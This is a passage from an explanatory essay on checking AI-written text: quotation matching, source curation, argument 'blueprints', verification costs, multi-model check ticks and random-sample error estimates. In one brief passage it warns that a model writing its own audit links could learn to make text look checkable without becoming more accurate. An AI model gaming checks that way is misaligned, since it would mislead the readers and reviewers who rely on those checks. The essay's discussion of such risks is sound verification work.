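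Simple software can also check a quotation by searching the cited page for the exact words. This takes almost no time and doesn't rely on a language model that might share the writer's errors. If the words aren't there, somebody invented or altered the quotation. Even if they are, the reader still has to decide whether they support the claim and whether the page is accurate.

Choosing the sources before drafting also makes checking easier. If a person picks five good documents and tells the model to use only those, a checker has to judge the reliability of five sources instead of up to 60, and knows where to look for each claim. The model may still add things that aren't in the documents. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which models summarised documents they had been given. The latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates of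 6.5 to 19.2 percent, and all four did worse than GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

Writers can also make fewer claims. One person would need 34 minutes to check an average answer in the Japanese collection, but only nine to check its central claims. Cutting everything else would also have removed 180 of the 250 false claims, but it would have removed useful warnings too. For example, Niwa and colleagues class as supplementary the claim that hospital treatment may incur a fee, which the reader with the scraped knee needed to know. Writers should cut claims that no reader would miss, and identifying those takes some judgement.

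### Linking claims to evidence and to each other

A list of sources doesn't show which claims depend on which. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that a scientific paper's author knows how its claims, evidence and assumptions fit together, but prose hides much of this, so every reviewer has to reconstruct the argument before checking it. AI has made papers much easier to write, but not much easier to review.

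Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a diagram in which each claim, piece of evidence, assumption and definition has its own box, with links such as "supports" or "contradicts" between them. A reviewer can pick one claim, look only at what supports it, and attach an objection there. Software can flag simple problems, such as a claim marked as supported but linked to no evidence.

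A blueprint would have helped the beginner who learned a false definition of Spearman's coefficient. It would have linked the forecast of 31,000 bacteria back to the definition, so anyone who corrected the definition could see that the forecast had to change too.

Ma has built working software for making blueprints, but the claim that they save reviewers time is untested, and Ma calls it a hypothesis. Proposed tests include timing people as they make and check blueprints, and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without them. However, a language model can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma accepts this and argues only that blueprints would make some inconsistencies easier to spot.

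*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) proposes a research agenda along similar lines and divides the cost of verification into three parts. Representation cost is the work of putting a text into a form that people can check, checking cost is the work of doing the checks, and trust cost is the work of finding out whether the checks are reliable. For example, trust cost includes testing an automated fact-checker on claims with known answers before relying on it.

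Qian and Ge's main example is a report that a new method scored 58.1 on a test, up from 52.3 for the old one. Both numbers are right, but they come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is meaningless. A reviewer who reruns the new method will get 58.1 again and miss the problem. If the report links each number to the settings that produced it, a program can compare the settings first. In their illustration, which uses made-up figures, this takes three seconds, while rerunning the method takes 40 minutes of computing. Their agenda describes tasks and measurements for others to try.

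They also warn that the system that writes the text would often write the links and records too. It could learn to produce text that looks easy to check without becoming more accurate, just as models learned to produce polished prose.

### Machine-verified documents

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *LLM verification* (2025), predicted that readers will start to demand proof of checking, and that people will publish documents with a checklist at the top. The checklist would show whether the document passed checks by each of Claude, Gemini and GPT for accurate facts, consistent logic, a new central idea and readable writing. Mathematicians already check proofs with Lean, and programmers test code automatically. Cunningham thinks automated checking will spread to other work as models get better at it. He also suggests asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it.

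If this works, an unknown author could show that a piece is good without relying on a reputation. But Cunningham distinguishes qualities that people can judge from the text itself, such as whether a joke is funny, from those that depend on the outside world. The second kind, which includes factual accuracy, takes a lot of work to verify. The tick for accuracy is therefore likely to be among the least reliable on the list, even though it matters most for explanatory text.

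Three ticks are also weaker evidence than they look, because the models may miss the same errors. Suppose each model misses a third of false claims. All three would miss a given false claim about 4 percent of the time if their misses were independent (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓), but 33 percent of the time if they all missed the same ones. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A writer can also keep editing and rerunning the check until every box has a tick, which may remove the errors or only the wording that exposed them.

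A verdict on each claim, with the date and the passage that decided it, would be harder to fake and more useful than one tick for the whole document. Readers could then test a few of the verdicts themselves.

### Checking a random sample

A checker can estimate a text's error rate by checking a random sample of its claims instead of all of them. Suppose someone checks 60 randomly chosen claims from a long text and finds that all are correct. If 5 percent of the claims in the text were false, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The checker can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. More generally, if *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

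In a report with 300 claims, a 5% limit on the error rate allows up to 15 false claims. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being a fifth of the report, lowers the limit slightly, but up to 13 of the 240 unchecked claims could still be false.

The next table shows the chance that a sample from this report contains at least one false claim, at three minutes per claim.

| Claims checked | Time | 3 false claims (1%) | 15 false claims (5%) | 30 false claims (10%) |
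|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 10% | 41% | 66% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 19% | 65% | 89% |
| 60 | 3 hours | 49% | 97% | 99.9% |

A checker who samples claims for an hour will usually expose a bad report, but even after three hours will miss a few scattered errors about half the time. To be 95 percent confident that the report contains fewer than three false claims, the checker would need to find 189 correct claims in a row, which takes more than nine hours. Sampling can show that a report is poor, or that it isn't terrible, but not that it is free of errors.

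The calculation works only if every claim has the same chance of selection. The checker can number the claims and use a random number generator to pick them. Checking the first 60 isn't a valid substitute, because errors cluster and the first few pages may be the most accurate. If the selection is random, clustering doesn't affect the limit.

The checker must also judge the sampled claims correctly. Someone who catches only two thirds of the false claims they look at could pass 60 claims in a row even if about 7 percent of the report's claims, or 22, were false. The two models in Hobbs and Hinson's program caught about two thirds of unsupported claims, so using a less expensive checker on a sample is a poor way to save money.

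If the sample contains errors, the checker should correct them and then either check the rest of the text, starting near those errors, or send it back to its author. Two false claims in a sample of 60 suggest an error rate of about 3 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 10 percent.

### Combining a sample with a full check

Checking every important claim and then sampling from the rest is better than randomly sampling all the claims, which may miss the one that matters most. The important claims include direct answers to the reader's question, definitions that later steps depend on, and anything that could lose someone money or harm their health if it were wrong.

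Suppose 40 of a report's 300 claims are important. Checking those 40 takes two hours. The checker then checks 60 of the other 260, chosen at random, which takes another three hours. If all 60 are correct, the checker can be 95 percent confident that the report has no more than 11 false claims left, none of them important. This takes five hours, while checking every claim would take 15.

The checker chose the 40 important claims deliberately, so they are weak evidence about the other 260 and need to be counted separately from the random sample.

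An automated checker can add a third layer. At the rates in the earlier example, with 1 percent of the claims false, it would flag about 30 of the 260 less important claims. A person could check those first, then draw the random sample of 60 from the claims the software had passed. In total, the person would check 130 claims in six and a half hours. The sample also tests the software, because any false claim in it is one the software missed.

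Sampling is pointless for a short answer because it contains too few claims. A reader of the ambulance answer should check the claim about the fee and perhaps the phone number. None of these methods would reveal that the answer left out a hospital charge, so some of the time saved is best spent looking for omissions.
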